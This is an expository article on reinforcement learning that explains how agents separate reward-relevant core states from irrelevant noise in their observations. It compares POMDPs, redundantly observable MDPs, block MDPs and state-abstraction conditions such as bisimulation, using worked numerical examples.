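# Core states and irrelevant noise in reinforcement learning, and what they explain about an agent's decisions

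## States, observations and rewards in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how an agent can learn, by trial and error, to collect as much reward as possible over time. The agent may be a program that plays chess, a controller that sets the temperature of a vat of bacteria, or a robot. Agents usually observe a lot that has no bearing on their reward, which slows their learning and makes it harder for people to see why they act as they do. Researchers therefore try to separate the *core state*, the part of an observation that determines which actions lead to which rewards, from the rest, which is called *noise*.

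Sutton and Barto (2018), in the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, describe a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. It has sensors for detecting cans, an arm and a gripper, a navigation system and a rechargeable battery. The part of the robot that decides how to look for cans considers only whether the battery's charge is high or low. The robot's other sensor readings help it steer and grip but don't affect this decision. Sutton and Barto chose these two states by hand, as designers normally do, and they describe such choices as "more art than science". An agent in an unfamiliar environment may have no designer to choose its states.

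### The decision problem

The *agent* is whatever learns and decides, and its *environment* is everything it interacts with. Sutton and Barto count anything the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment, so a robot's motors, sensors and battery lie outside the agent. Time runs in steps. At step $t$ the agent is in a *state* $S_t$ and chooses an *action* $A_t$. One step later it receives a *reward* $R_{t+1}$, which is a single number, and arrives in a new state $S_{t+1}$.

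The can-collecting robot has two states, high and low battery charge. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, if its charge is low, go home to recharge. Each can earns it a reward of 1. If the battery runs out during a search, someone has to rescue the robot, and the reward is −3. A search that starts with a high charge leaves it high with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise reduces it to low. A search that starts with a low charge leaves it low with probability $\beta$ and otherwise drains the battery.

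This is a small example of a *Markov decision process*, or MDP, a decision problem in which the current state and action fix the probabilities of the next state and reward. One function describes it:

$$p(s', r \mid s, a) = \Pr\{S_{t+1}=s',\ R_{t+1}=r \mid S_t=s,\ A_t=a\}.$$

The function contains the *action-reward contingency*, meaning the rules that connect actions in each state to rewards, both the next reward and the ones that come later by way of the states in between. That the earlier history adds nothing once the current state is known is the *Markov property*. Sutton and Barto treat it as a demand on the state rather than on the world: the state has to include every aspect of the past that makes a difference to the future. Where a single observation falls short of this, the designer can often repair the matter by putting the last few time steps into the state, as Abel (2020), in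 *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, points out. (Problems with a hidden state, which the agent has to infer, are a subject of their own.)

The Markov property sets a minimum for what a state must contain, but it allows irrelevant information too. Suppose the robot's state also included the time on the office clock. The property would still hold, because the next clock reading follows from the present one, but the robot would have a separate state for every minute of the day at each level of charge, with no benefit. A valid MDP can therefore be highly redundant, and most of the difficulties discussed below stem from this redundancy.

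### Values and the Bellman equation

The agent's goal is the *return*, the sum of its future rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The *discount factor* $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0$, only the next reward counts. At $\gamma = 0.95$, a reward fourteen steps away counts for about half its value, and a reward of 1 at every step has a discounted total of $1/(1-0.95) = 20$.

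A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Two quantities measure how good a policy is. The *value* of a state is the return the agent can expect if it starts there and follows the policy, and the *action value* $Q$ is the return it can expect if it first takes a particular action and follows the policy from then on:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid S_t = s], \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid S_t = s, A_t = a].$$

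Since the return from one step is the next reward plus $\gamma$ times the return from the step after, values obey a recursive relation, the Bellman equation. For a given policy the equation averages over the actions that the policy might choose. To get the equation for the best possible policy, *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) replaces that average with a maximum over actions. In terms of $Q$, the optimal Bellman equation is

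$$Q^*(s,a) = \sum_{s',r} p(s',r \mid s,a)\,\bigl[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') \,\bigr], \qquad V^*(s) = \max_a Q^*(s,a).$$

In words, the value of an action is the reward it brings on the next step plus the discounted value of the best action available in the state it leads to. An action with no immediate reward can therefore be the best choice. Recharging earns the robot nothing, but it leads for certain to a high charge, so its value is $\gamma V^*(\text{high})$, which may well exceed the value of another search on a weak battery. The lecture notes *MDP Basics* show that the optimal value function is the equation's only solution, and that any policy that is greedy with respect to that function is optimal. An agent that knows $Q^*$ can therefore take the action with the highest value in its current state. It doesn't need to randomise or remember how it got there.

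A learning agent does not know $p$ at first. Abel distinguishes *model-based* methods, which estimate the transition probabilities and rewards and compute a policy from them, from *model-free* methods such as Q-learning, which adjust estimates of $Q$ directly after each experience. In their basic form, both kinds keep separate records for every pair of state and action. Q-learning is guaranteed to converge to the optimal policy only under certain conditions, one of which is that the agent tries every pair infinitely often. An agent that distinguishes more states therefore has more records to keep and more pairs to try.

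### Grouping observations

An *observation* is what the agent's sensors deliver at one time step. A *state abstraction* is a rule that sorts observations into groups, which the agent then treats as single states. Formally it is a function

$$\phi : O \to Z$$

from the set of observations $O$ to a smaller set of groups $Z$. (Most of the literature writes it as a function on states. The two come to the same thing where each observation already satisfies the Markov property.)

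Abel gives the example of a hiker walking back to camp. As she approaches a bridge, the clouds shift, the breeze picks up and a bird flies by. None of this matters for crossing the bridge, and six states (a few regions of the woods, the bridge and the camp) are enough to plan her route. Abel adds that the same six states would be entirely inadequate for other problems. A hiker who wanted to photograph birds would need different states for the same forest, so we cannot sort observations into relevant and irrelevant until we know what earns the reward.

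The definition of $\phi$ allows any observations to be grouped together, but a bad grouping can make good behaviour impossible, so researchers add requirements. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which treats concepts as a special case of state abstraction, requires all members of a group to have nearly the same action values under the optimal policy. Other conditions are stricter or looser, and they differ in what counts as irrelevant.

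### Four core states among sixty-four observations

The definitions are easier to check on a task small enough to solve by hand. The one used here is adapted from *Goal-oriented inference of environment from redundant observations* (Takahashi, Fukai and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the term "core states" for the reward-relevant states in problems of this kind and used the task to test a learning method. The task has four core states, $c_0$ to $c_3$, and two actions, $a_0$ and $a_1$. The agent receives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 on entering $c_1$ or $c_3$, and with probability 0.1 on entering $c_0$ or $c_2$. Staying in a state counts as entering it again. The paper shows the transition probabilities only as arrows of different thickness, so the numbers below are illustrative, chosen to give the same best actions as the original task.

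| Core state | Chance of reward on entering | Where $a_0$ leads | Where $a_1$ leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| $c_0$ | 0.1 | $c_3$ (0.9), $c_0$ (0.1) | $c_1$ (0.9), $c_0$ (0.1) |
| $c_1$ | 0.9 | $c_2$ (0.9), $c_1$ (0.1) | $c_0$ (0.9), $c_1$ (0.1) |
| $c_2$ | 0.1 | $c_3$ (0.1), $c_2$ (0.9) | $c_1$ (0.9), $c_2$ (0.1) |
| $c_3$ | 0.9 | $c_3$ (0.9), $c_2$ (0.1) | $c_2$ (0.9), $c_3$ (0.1) |

The best state for the agent is $c_3$, where $a_0$ keeps it in a high-reward state with probability 0.9. Occasionally it slips to $c_2$. From there it can try $a_0$, which leads straight back but succeeds with probability only 0.1, or take $a_1$ and return through $c_1$ and $c_0$. The direct route takes ten steps on average, while the detour takes about 3.3 because each of its three moves succeeds with probability 0.9.

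With a discount factor of 0.95, the solution of the optimal Bellman equation is $V^*(c_0) \approx 15.48$, $V^*(c_1) \approx 14.82$, $V^*(c_2) \approx 14.91$ and $V^*(c_3) \approx 15.42$. These numbers can be checked one state at a time. For $c_2$ and the detour,

$$Q^*(c_2,a_1) = 0.9\,(0.9 + 0.95 \times 14.82) + 0.1\,(0.1 + 0.95 \times 14.91) \approx 13.48 + 1.43 = 14.91,$$

and for the direct attempt,

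$$Q^*(c_2,a_0) = 0.1\,(0.9 + 0.95 \times 15.42) + 0.9\,(0.1 + 0.95 \times 14.91) \approx 1.55 + 12.84 = 14.39.$$

The larger of the two is 14.91, which equals the $c_2$ used in the calculation, as the equation requires. The other values in the table come from the same arithmetic applied to the other states.

| Core state | $Q^*(c, a_0)$ | $Q^*(c, a_1)$ | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| $c_0$ | 15.48 | 14.96 | $a_0$ |
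| $c_1$ | 14.33 | 14.82 | $a_1$ |
| $c_2$ | 14.39 | 14.91 | $a_1$ |
| $c_3$ | 15.42 | 14.39 | $a_0$ |

The gaps between the columns look small compared with the values, because a single wrong action delays the agent only briefly if it acts well afterwards. Repeated mistakes reduce its reward much more. An agent that always takes the best action spends three quarters of its time in $c_3$ and receives about 0.77 reward per step in the long run.

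In $c_0$, both actions have an expected reward of 0.82 on the next step, since each leads to a high-reward state with probability 0.9. In $c_1$, both have an expected reward of 0.18. An agent with $\gamma = 0$ would have no reason to prefer either action in those two states, so the preference in the table comes entirely from later rewards.

The agent also cannot group the states by reward probability alone, because a usable grouping must take into account where the actions lead. Takahashi and colleagues deliberately gave $c_0$ and $c_2$ the same low reward probability, and $c_1$ and $c_3$ the same high one, although the two states in each pair require opposite actions. If an abstraction merged each pair and the agent always took the same action within a group, it would have four possible policies. With the transition probabilities above, the best of these yields a reward of 0.5 per step,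 well below 0.77.

So far the agent has seen the core state directly. In the full task, each observation also contains four noise bits. These bits follow their own rules, which may depend on the last action or reward, but they don't affect the reward or the movement between core states. Four core states combined with $2^4 = 16$ noise patterns make 64 possible observations. The right abstraction is $\phi(c, n) = c$, which keeps the core state $c$ and drops the noise bits $n$. All 16 observations that share a core state have the same action values, so a table of $Q^*$ over the observations has 128 entries, made up of the eight values given earlier, each appearing 16 times. A full table of transition probabilities grows even more, from 32 entries to 8,192.

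An agent without the abstraction has to learn about each copy separately. R-Max, a model-based algorithm that Abel describes, assumes that an action earns the maximum reward in a state until it has tried the action there a set number of times. If it needs $m$ trials for each state-action pair, it needs $8m$ to learn the core states and $128m$ to learn the observations. The copies also make the policy harder for people to understand, since a diagram of it has 64 nodes even though the policy fits in four lines. *Reward-oriented environment inference on reinforcement learning* (Takahashi, Fukai and colleagues, 2022) gives the many apparent patterns that reward-independent observables create as a reason why an AI system's operating principles are hard to explain.

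Takahashi and colleagues encode each observation as a list of 64 numbers with a single 1 and zeros everywhere else, so any two observations differ by the same amount. The agent therefore can't tell from the lists which observations share a core state, and can find out only from what its actions lead to.

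## How partially observable and redundantly observable problems differ

Every observation in the 64-observation task contains all the information the agent needs, plus four bits it doesn't need. Decision theorists have studied the opposite problem, in which observations lack needed information, for much longer. For example, officials who set yearly limits on duck hunting have to rely on field counts, which only estimate the number of birds. Williams and Brown (2022), in *Partial observability and management of ecological systems*, use this case to explain how people can make good decisions about a system they cannot fully observe.

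The two difficulties need opposite remedies. The officials have to combine this year's count with what they learned in earlier years, while the agent in the 64-observation task has to discard part of each observation. A problem can have both difficulties, and then the remedies can interfere with each other.

### Hidden states and beliefs

A *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, has a state $s$ that the agent never sees directly. Takahashi and colleagues describe it with three rules:

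$$p(s' \mid s, a), \qquad p(r \mid s), \qquad p(o \mid s).$$

The transition rule and the reward rule make up the action-reward contingency, as in an ordinary MDP. The observation rule $p(o \mid s)$ describes the sensors, giving the probability of each observation when the state is $s$. (In more general versions, the reward and the observation can also depend on the action.)

Since one observation may be compatible with several states, the agent keeps a *belief* $b(s)$, the probability of each state given everything it has done and seen so far. After an action $a$ and a new observation $o'$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

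$$b'(s') = \frac{p(o' \mid s') \sum_s p(s' \mid s,a)\, b(s)}{\sum_{s''} p(o' \mid s'') \sum_s p(s'' \mid s,a)\, b(s)}.$$

The sum in the numerator uses the transition rule to predict the next state from the old belief. Multiplying by $p(o' \mid s')$ gives more weight to states that make the new observation likely, and dividing by the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The usual small example puts a tiger behind one of two doors and treasure behind the other, with equal probability. In the version on the tutorial page *Tiger*, the agent can open a door at once or pay to listen first, and what it hears may be wrong. Suppose that listening gives the right answer 85% of the time and that the tiger stays where it is. The agent's belief that the tiger is on the left starts at 0.5. After one growl from the left it is

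$$\frac{0.85 \times 0.5}{0.85 \times 0.5 + 0.15 \times 0.5} = 0.85,$$

and after a second growl from the same side it is

$$\frac{0.85 \times 0.85}{0.85 \times 0.85 + 0.15 \times 0.15} = \frac{0.7225}{0.745} \approx 0.97.$$

If the second growl had come from the right, the belief would have returned to 0.5. If the tiger could change doors between readings with probability 0.1, the belief of 0.85 would fall to 0.78 before the second reading, and a growl matching the first would raise it only to about 0.95.

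Suppose finding the treasure gives a reward of 10 and meeting the tiger gives a reward of -100. After one growl from the left, opening the right-hand door has an expected reward of $0.85 \times 10 - 0.15 \times 100 = -6.5$. After two, the expected reward is about 6.7. The latest observation is a growl from the left in both cases, so a rule based only on the latest observation can't get both decisions right. The agent needs memory, but it doesn't have to store the whole history, because the belief already contains everything in the history that is relevant to the state.

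Planning with beliefs is much harder than planning with known states. Even with two states, the belief can be any number between 0 and 1, so, as Williams and Brown point out, nobody can list every combination of belief and action as one can list states and actions in a small MDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, applied techniques from operations research to the problem. Treating the latest estimate as the true state is simpler, but it can go badly. Williams and Brown cite research on the Argentine hake, a commercial fish, in which harvest rules that assumed perfect measurement of the stock could cause the fishery to collapse.

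### Core states and noise

In a *redundantly observable Markov decision process*, or ROMDP, nothing that matters is hidden. The observation is the direct product of a core and noise, $o = (c, n)$, which means that any core state can appear together with any noise pattern. Takahashi and colleagues again give three rules:

$$p(c' \mid c, a), \qquad p(r \mid c), \qquad p(n' \mid n, a, r).$$

As in the 64-observation task, the noise may respond to actions and rewards but never influences the core or the reward. For example, a lamp that lights up after every reward is noise, because switching it on or off by hand would not change the rewards the agent can get.

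Once the agent has the map $\phi$ from observations to core states, it can act without memory, because the current observation determines the core state, which determines the best action. But the map is hard to find, since there are about $10^{37}$ ways to sort 64 observations into four groups.

### A special case that needs different methods

Takahashi and colleagues call the ROMDP "a special case of POMDP without partial observability". This sounds like a contradiction, but it is formally correct. Take a POMDP whose hidden state is the pair $(c, n)$, and give it a sensor that reports the pair without error. After one observation the belief puts probability 1 on a single state, and there is nothing left to infer. Any method that can solve POMDPs in general can therefore solve a ROMDP. (If the noise responds to rewards, the hidden state must also include the last reward, since the next noise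 pattern depends on it.)

The core alone can be the hidden state, with the noise treated as sensor error, only if the noise has no memory. In a POMDP, the observation depends only on the current state, so if a noise bit at one step helps predict the same bit at the next, the state has to include it. With noise of this kind, an accurate POMDP model has 64 states, although four are enough to choose the best actions.

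A model that learns by predicting observations will tend towards using all 64 states. In one version of the task, each noise bit flips with probability 0.1 at every step. Storing a noise bit reduces the uncertainty about its next value from one bit, the same as a coin toss, to about 0.47 bits. Each stored bit therefore improves the prediction of the next observation by about 0.53 bits per step, but doubles the number of states, from 4 to 8 and so on up to 64. Given enough data, a criterion based on how accurately a model predicts observations will favour each doubling, even though none of them improves the prediction of reward. Complete environment inference (CEI), the observation-predicting method that Takahashi and colleagues tested, did end up with 64 states.

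If the noise bits were fresh coin tosses at every step, storing them would not help to predict anything. Such a model fills up when the noise has patterns worth learning. *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* (Lamb, Islam and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a divided freeway. A network that learns by reconstructing camera images will have a different internal state for every arrangement of cars on the far side of the barrier, although none of those cars can get in the agent's way.

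Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, found the same problem in models that learn from robot videos. Such a model compresses the change between two successive frames into a short code, then reconstructs the second frame from the first frame and the code. Ideally the code would represent only the robot's action. To check whether it did, they used pairs of recordings in which different-looking robots made the same movement. They computed the code from a first frame with one robot and a second frame with the other, then had the model predict what would follow the first frame. The predicted image resembled the other robot. Its quality was 7.3 decibels below that of a normal reconstruction when measured against the correct next frame, but only 1.9 decibels below the comparable figure when measured against the frame with the wrong robot. So the code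 carried the robot's appearance along with its movement. Lee and colleagues also proved that, in a simplified linear model, any code that minimises the reconstruction error contains some of the next frame's noise, as long as the noise varies in every direction.

A ROMDP is a special case of a POMDP, so existing methods can solve it, but that is no reason to think they will find the four core states.

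### Models in which one observation is enough

Other researchers have defined problems similar to the ROMDP. These problems differ mainly in what the irrelevant part of an observation can do.

Du, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2019), in *Provably efficient RL with Rich Observations via Latent State Decoding*, introduced the *block MDP* for agents that receive rich observations such as images. It has a small number of latent states with a transition rule $p(s' \mid s, a)$, and each latent state produces observations $x$ with probabilities $q(x \mid s)$. Up to this point it is a POMDP. Du and colleagues then add the assumption that no observation can come from two different latent states. The observations therefore form separate blocks, one for each latent state, and there is a perfect decoder $f^*$ that maps each observation to the state behind it. The observations themselves then have the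 Markov property:

$$P(x' \mid x, a) = p(s' \mid s, a)\; q(x' \mid s'), \qquad \text{where } s = f^*(x) \text{ and } s' = f^*(x').$$

The right-hand side depends on the present observation $x$ only through its latent state. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes this property in its definition of the block MDP. Irrelevant detail therefore cannot persist from one observation to the next unless the latent state includes it. For example, two photographs of the same street may differ in their grain, but a cloud cannot drift from one photograph into the next unless the latent state tracks it. A ROMDP with persistent noise fits the definition only if we count each of the 64 combinations of core and noise as a separate latent state, in which case the block structure gives no reduction.

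Du and colleagues also leave reward out of the definition, because they want the agent to learn how to reach every latent state. Two latent states remain distinct even if an agent seeking reward could treat them alike, which is another reason latent states can be finer than core states.

*To Distill or Decide?* (2025) treats the block MDP as a special case of the partially observable problems in which the agent can work out the state exactly from its last few observations. In a block MDP, a single observation is enough. Block MDPs are computationally easy when there are few enough observations to list, as in the 64-observation task. The theoretically interesting cases are those with too many observations to list, such as images.

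Azizzadenesheli, Lazaric and Anandkumar (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning in Rich-Observation MDPs using Spectral Methods*, had earlier studied essentially the same structure under the name *rich-observation MDP*. They also abbreviate it to ROMDP, so the abbreviation stands for two different models in the literature. In the rich-observation model, too, every observation comes from exactly one hidden state and the irrelevant detail has no memory. The lack of memory matters in practice because their learning method uses three successive observations and requires them to be independent of one another once the middle hidden state and the action taken there are fixed. Persistent noise breaks this condition, because a cloud in the first image makes a cloud in the third more likely whatever the hidden state in between.

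Their paper also shows how much easier a problem becomes when each observation identifies the state. For POMDPs in general, finding the best policy without memory is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. In a rich-observation MDP, finding that policy amounts to solving a standard MDP. The same is true of redundantly observable problems once the agent knows the core states.

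Efroni, Misra and colleagues (2021), in *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics*, extended the block MDP to noise that does have a memory. They describe an agent walking along a path beside a pond. Its camera records where it is, but also ducks, passers-by, swaying trees and changes in the light, all of which follow patterns of their own. In the resulting *exogenous block MDP*, the latent state has an endogenous part $s$ and an exogenous part $\xi$. They start out independently and change independently:

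$$T(s', \xi' \mid s, \xi, a) = T(s' \mid s, a)\; T_\xi(\xi' \mid \xi).$$

The action $a$ does not appear in the rule for $\xi$, so the ducks can behave in complicated ways but cannot respond to the agent. Using this restriction, Efroni and colleagues proved that when the endogenous state changes almost deterministically, the amount of data an agent needs does not grow with the number of exogenous states.

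The ROMDP drops this restriction. If a duck flies off whenever the agent comes near, and no reward depends on it, the duck is noise in a ROMDP but belongs to the endogenous part of an exogenous block MDP. The two definitions can give quite different counts of the states that matter in the same task. Takahashi and colleagues tried several kinds of noise bit. With four bits that change by themselves, the 64-observation task has four endogenous states, the same as its core states. When the four bits respond to actions instead, it has 64 endogenous states but still only four core states. But the exogenous block MDP lets an agent separate $s$ from $\xi$ before it has received any reward, and the separation remains useful when the agent's goal changes.

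| Model | Does one observation identify the state? | What irrelevant detail in the next observation may depend on |
|---|---|---|
| POMDP | Not in general | No separate noise; whatever persists belongs to the state |
| Block MDP, rich-observation MDP | Yes | The next latent state only |
| Exogenous block MDP | Yes | The present noise |
| Redundantly observable MDP | Yes | The present noise, the action and the reward |

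### When part of the core is hidden

Most real environments probably belong to none of these classes. A robot's camera shows a great deal that it doesn't need and fails to show what is behind the next door. Takahashi and colleagues describe this mixed case by comparing two sets. Let $S$ be the smallest state that determines the action-reward contingency, and $O$ what the agent observes. In a POMDP, the agent sees only some of what matters, $O \subseteq S$. In a ROMDP, everything that matters lies within what it sees, $S = C \subseteq O$. In the mixed case the two sets overlap,

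$$S \cap O = C,$$

and $C$ is now only the visible part of what matters. (The symbols make most sense as sets of variables, such as "battery charge" or "position of the lamp", rather than sets of states.) The agent has to infer the part of $S$ that lies outside $O$, and discard the part of $O$ that lies outside $S$. Takahashi and colleagues call this the most general class of environments, but they develop their method only for the ROMDP.

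An agent can't simply discard the noise first and infer the core state afterwards. Suppose the agent cannot see the core state and receives no reward signal while it acts, but can see the lamp that lights up after every reward. If high-reward states give a reward with probability 0.9 and low-reward states with probability 0.1, and both are equally likely, a lit lamp raises the probability that the agent has just been in a high-reward state from 0.5 to 0.9. The lamp still has no effect on reward and lies outside $S$, but it is now evidence about $S$, so an agent that had learned to ignore it would be worse off.

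A *predictive state representation* avoids hidden states by describing the agent's situation entirely through the probabilities of what it would observe in the future. It uses *tests*, such as "if I move right and then left, I will see the travel zone and then the loading zone". The model can compute the probabilities of all tests from those of a few well-chosen ones. Everything in it refers to actions and observations, so researchers generally consider it easier to learn than a model with hidden states.

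*Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations* (Baisero and Amato, 2021) showed that a predictive state representation can predict every future observation correctly and still be unable to represent the reward. Its main example is a corridor of five cells. The agent earns a reward for picking up a load at one end, if it is not already carrying one, and another for putting the load down at the other end. It observes only whether it is at the loading end, at the unloading end or somewhere in between, not whether it is carrying a load. There are ten states, because the agent can be loaded or unloaded in each cell. But the load doesn't affect any future observation, so the predictive representation merges the two states in each cell and distinguishes only five situations.

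The reward depends on whether the agent is carrying a load, which the merged representation no longer distinguishes. The closest approximation it allows is a reward of 0.5 at either end, with or without a load. The best behaviour under the true rewards is to go back and forth, whereas under the approximation it is to walk to one end and stay there. In Baisero and Amato's simulations, the policy derived from the approximation earned an average return of 0.6 on the true task, compared with 4.5 for the optimal policy and 1.2 for choosing actions at random.

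The matrix $U$ contains the probability of each chosen test from each state, with one row per state and one column per test. The matrix $R$ contains the rewards, with one row per state and one column per action. A linear predictive model can represent the rewards exactly if and only if every column of $R$ is a linear combination of the columns of $U$. In the corridor, the loaded and unloaded states in the same cell have identical rows in $U$, so no linear combination can give them different rewards. A nonlinear formula would also fail, because it would receive the same input for both states.

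The condition usually holds. Of 63 standard test problems, 55 satisfied it. When it fails, the damage tends to be serious. Baisero and Amato could compute optimal policies for six of the other eight problems, and in five of those six, the predictive model led to a policy that earned less reward on average than the optimal one.

Baisero and Amato fix this by adding the expected rewards of possible futures to the quantities that the model predicts, without requiring the agent to observe its rewards. They object to treating the reward as another observation because rewards are often available only during training, and because an agent that sees its rewards can use them to infer the hidden state, which makes it a different problem. In all six problems, the resulting policies performed as well as the optimal ones. Such a model represents the load, but it must also predict every observation, including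 irrelevant ones such as ducks on a pond beside the corridor.

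## What it means for a variable to be irrelevant

Whether a variable is irrelevant depends on whether the agent needs to predict its rewards, know how much each action is worth, or only know which action is best. Ducks on a pond are clearly irrelevant to a robot that carries loads, because they make no difference to its reward. Weather is harder to judge if it changes how much reward an agent gets but never changes what the agent should do. A display that closely tracks the reward without affecting it is also harder to judge.

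### From equal rewards to equal best actions

In *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, Li, Walsh and Littman (2006) took five of the many existing rules for grouping states and ranked them by strictness. Each rule is a condition that two states must meet before an abstraction $\phi$ may group them together.

The strictest condition is *bisimulation*. If the states $s_1$ and $s_2$ share a group, then for every action $a$ and every group $G$,

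$$R(s_1,a) = R(s_2,a) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{s' \in G} p(s' \mid s_1,a) = \sum_{s' \in G} p(s' \mid s_2,a),$$

where $R(s,a)$ is the expected reward on the next step. The two states must earn the same and lead to the same groups with the same probabilities, but they need not lead to the same individual states. Abel describes an agent that has to walk down a wide, empty hallway to an exit at the far end. Its sideways position affects neither its reward nor its progress, so all the positions in a row can form one group. A grid of $N \times M$ positions shrinks to $M$ groups, where $M$ is the length of the hallway.

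In the 64-observation task, the map from observations to core states is also a bisimulation, because the noise bits affect neither the reward nor the movement between core states. Bisimulation keeps all four core states separate, because no two have the same expected next rewards for the two actions. Both actions have an expected next reward of 0.82 in $c_0$ and 0.18 in $c_1$. In $c_2$ the expected next reward is 0.18 for $a_0$ and 0.82 for $a_1$, and in $c_3$ it is 0.82 for $a_0$ and 0.18 for $a_1$.

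A looser condition requires the states in a group to have equal action values under every policy that treats members of the same group alike. Policies are restricted this way because one that chose actions based on a noise bit would make that bit affect the values. Suppose every action in one state earns 0.95 and ends the task, while every action in another earns nothing but leads to a third state, where every action earns 1 and ends the task. With a discount factor of 0.95, the first two states are both worth 0.95 under any policy. The looser condition therefore allows them to be grouped, but bisimulation separates them because their immediate rewards differ.

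A looser condition requires only that action values agree under the optimal policy. Two states may then differ in what would happen after a later mistake. For example, a trail that leads to a cliff path can be grouped with one that leads to a meadow path, as long as the best policy never leaves either path. The last two conditions are looser still. One requires the same best action with the same value, and the other requires only the same best action.

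*Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Walsh, Li and Littman) describes a grid world in which these last three conditions keep different variables. The state consists of the agent's coordinates $X$ and $Y$, a color and a counter. The agent can raise the color, for a penalty of 1 plus the color's current number, or raise the counter, for a penalty of 1, but neither action helps it. Grouping states by optimal action values removes the counter but not the color, because the penalty for raising the color depends on its current number. Grouping by the best action and its value removes the color too, leaving $X$ and $Y$. Grouping by the best action alone leaves only $X$. If the color and the counter have ten values each, each position has 100 states originally, ten without the counter, and one without the counter or the color.

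### When an agent can plan and learn with groups

Any grouping that meets a stricter condition also meets the looser ones, so the looser conditions make it possible to use fewer groups. However, some looser conditions don't guarantee good behaviour. An agent can plan with groups by building a smaller MDP in which the rewards and transitions of each group are weighted averages over its members. It can also learn with groups by running Q-learning with one record for each pair of group and action. Walsh and colleagues list what Li and colleagues proved about both methods.

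| What the members of a group share | Does planning give an optimal policy? | Does Q-learning give an optimal policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and transitions to groups (bisimulation) | Yes | Yes |
| Action values under every policy | Yes | Yes |
| Action values under the optimal policy | Yes | Yes |
| Best action and its value | Yes | Yes, but the estimates may never settle |
| Best action only | Not always | Not always |

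When the members of a group share only the best action and its value, the other actions may be worth more in some members than in others. The estimate for such an action depends on which members the agent has visited recently, so it can keep changing. But it is an average of values below the best action's, so the best action still has the highest estimate.

A small example shows how the loosest condition can fail. An agent starts at a fork, where action $a_0$ earns nothing and leads to room A, and action $a_1$ earns 1 and leads to room B. In either room, the agent takes one action and the task ends. Action $a_0$ earns 10 in room A and 2 in room B, while $a_1$ earns nothing in either. Since $a_0$ is the best action in both rooms, the condition allows the agent to merge them. With a discount factor of 0.95, taking $a_0$ at the fork is worth $0.95 \times 10 = 9.5$, and taking $a_1$ is worth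 $1 + 0.95 \times 2 = 2.9$. After the merge, both actions lead to the same group, which has a single value $V$ between 2 and 10. The agent therefore values $a_0$ at $0.95V$ and $a_1$ at $1 + 0.95V$, so it chooses $a_1$, the worse action, however much experience it gathers.

The agent could still represent the best policy, which is to take $a_0$ everywhere. Abel notes that being able to represent a good policy is necessary for learning it but does not ensure that the agent will learn it. Walsh and colleagues note that policy search may still work with such groups. Policy search compares whole policies by how much reward they earn, so it does not depend on the value of a merged group.

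In the four-state task, how the states are grouped depends on what counts as relevant. Grouping them by the probability of reward on entry gives $\{c_0, c_2\}$ and $\{c_1, c_3\}$, while grouping them by best action gives $\{c_0, c_3\}$ and $\{c_1, c_2\}$, so no two states are together in both groupings. An agent that groups by reward probability can earn at most 0.5 per step, but one that groups by best action can earn the best policy's 0.77. Planning with the best-action groups also finds the right policy in this task if the agent gives both members of each group equal weight.

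However, the two groups are poor predictors of what will happen next. After $a_1$ in the group $\{c_1, c_2\}$, the chance of a reward is 0.18 if the agent was in $c_1$ and 0.82 if it was in $c_2$. Every condition stricter than "same best action" separates all four states, because their optimal values all differ. The action values of $c_1$ and $c_2$ are within 0.1 of each other, so an approximate condition could merge them with a small loss in value.

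All five conditions were designed for finding the best policy. They may not suit estimating another policy's rewards, since that policy may respond to things the best one ignores. Suppose an agent takes $a_0$ whenever the first noise bit is 1 and $a_1$ whenever it is 0. The bit has no effect on the rules of the task, but predicting this agent's rewards requires taking it into account. *Forward and Backward State Abstractions for Off-policy Evaluation* (2024) introduces separate irrelevance conditions for evaluating one policy using data from another.

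### Rewards that the agent cannot influence

*Denoised MDPs* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2022) classifies information by whether the agent can control it and whether it affects the reward. Its example is a person who wakes up and wants to let in as much sunlight as possible. Opening the curtain scares away a bird resting nearby. The day is sunny, and a plane is crossing the sky.

| | Affects the reward | Does not affect the reward |
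|---|---|---|
| The agent can control it | Curtain | Bird |
| The agent cannot control it | Weather | Plane |

Bisimulation keeps the curtain and the weather. So does the redundantly observable MDP, whose core includes anything that affects reward. An exogenous block MDP puts the curtain and the bird in its endogenous part, because the person's actions affect both. Wang and colleagues argue that the person needs only the curtain.

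Their argument for ignoring the weather applies when its contribution simply adds to the rest of the reward. Let $x$ be the part of the state that the agent controls and $y$ a part that changes by itself and has no influence on $x$. If the reward is a sum, $r_x(x) + r_y(y)$, then the action values are a sum too:

$$Q^*(x, y, a) = Q^*_x(x, a) + V_y(y).$$

The term $V_y(y)$ is the discounted total of the rewards that $y$ will bring. It is the same for every action, so it cannot change which action is best.

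Suppose we add weather to the four-state task. It is sunny or cloudy, changes with probability 0.1 at each step whatever the agent does, and brings an extra reward of 0.5 on every sunny step. The weather adds 5.83 to every action value if it is sunny now and 4.17 if it is cloudy. In $c_2$ the two actions are then worth 20.22 and 20.74 when it is sunny, and 18.56 and 19.08 when it is cloudy. The second action is better by 0.52 in both cases, as it was without the weather.

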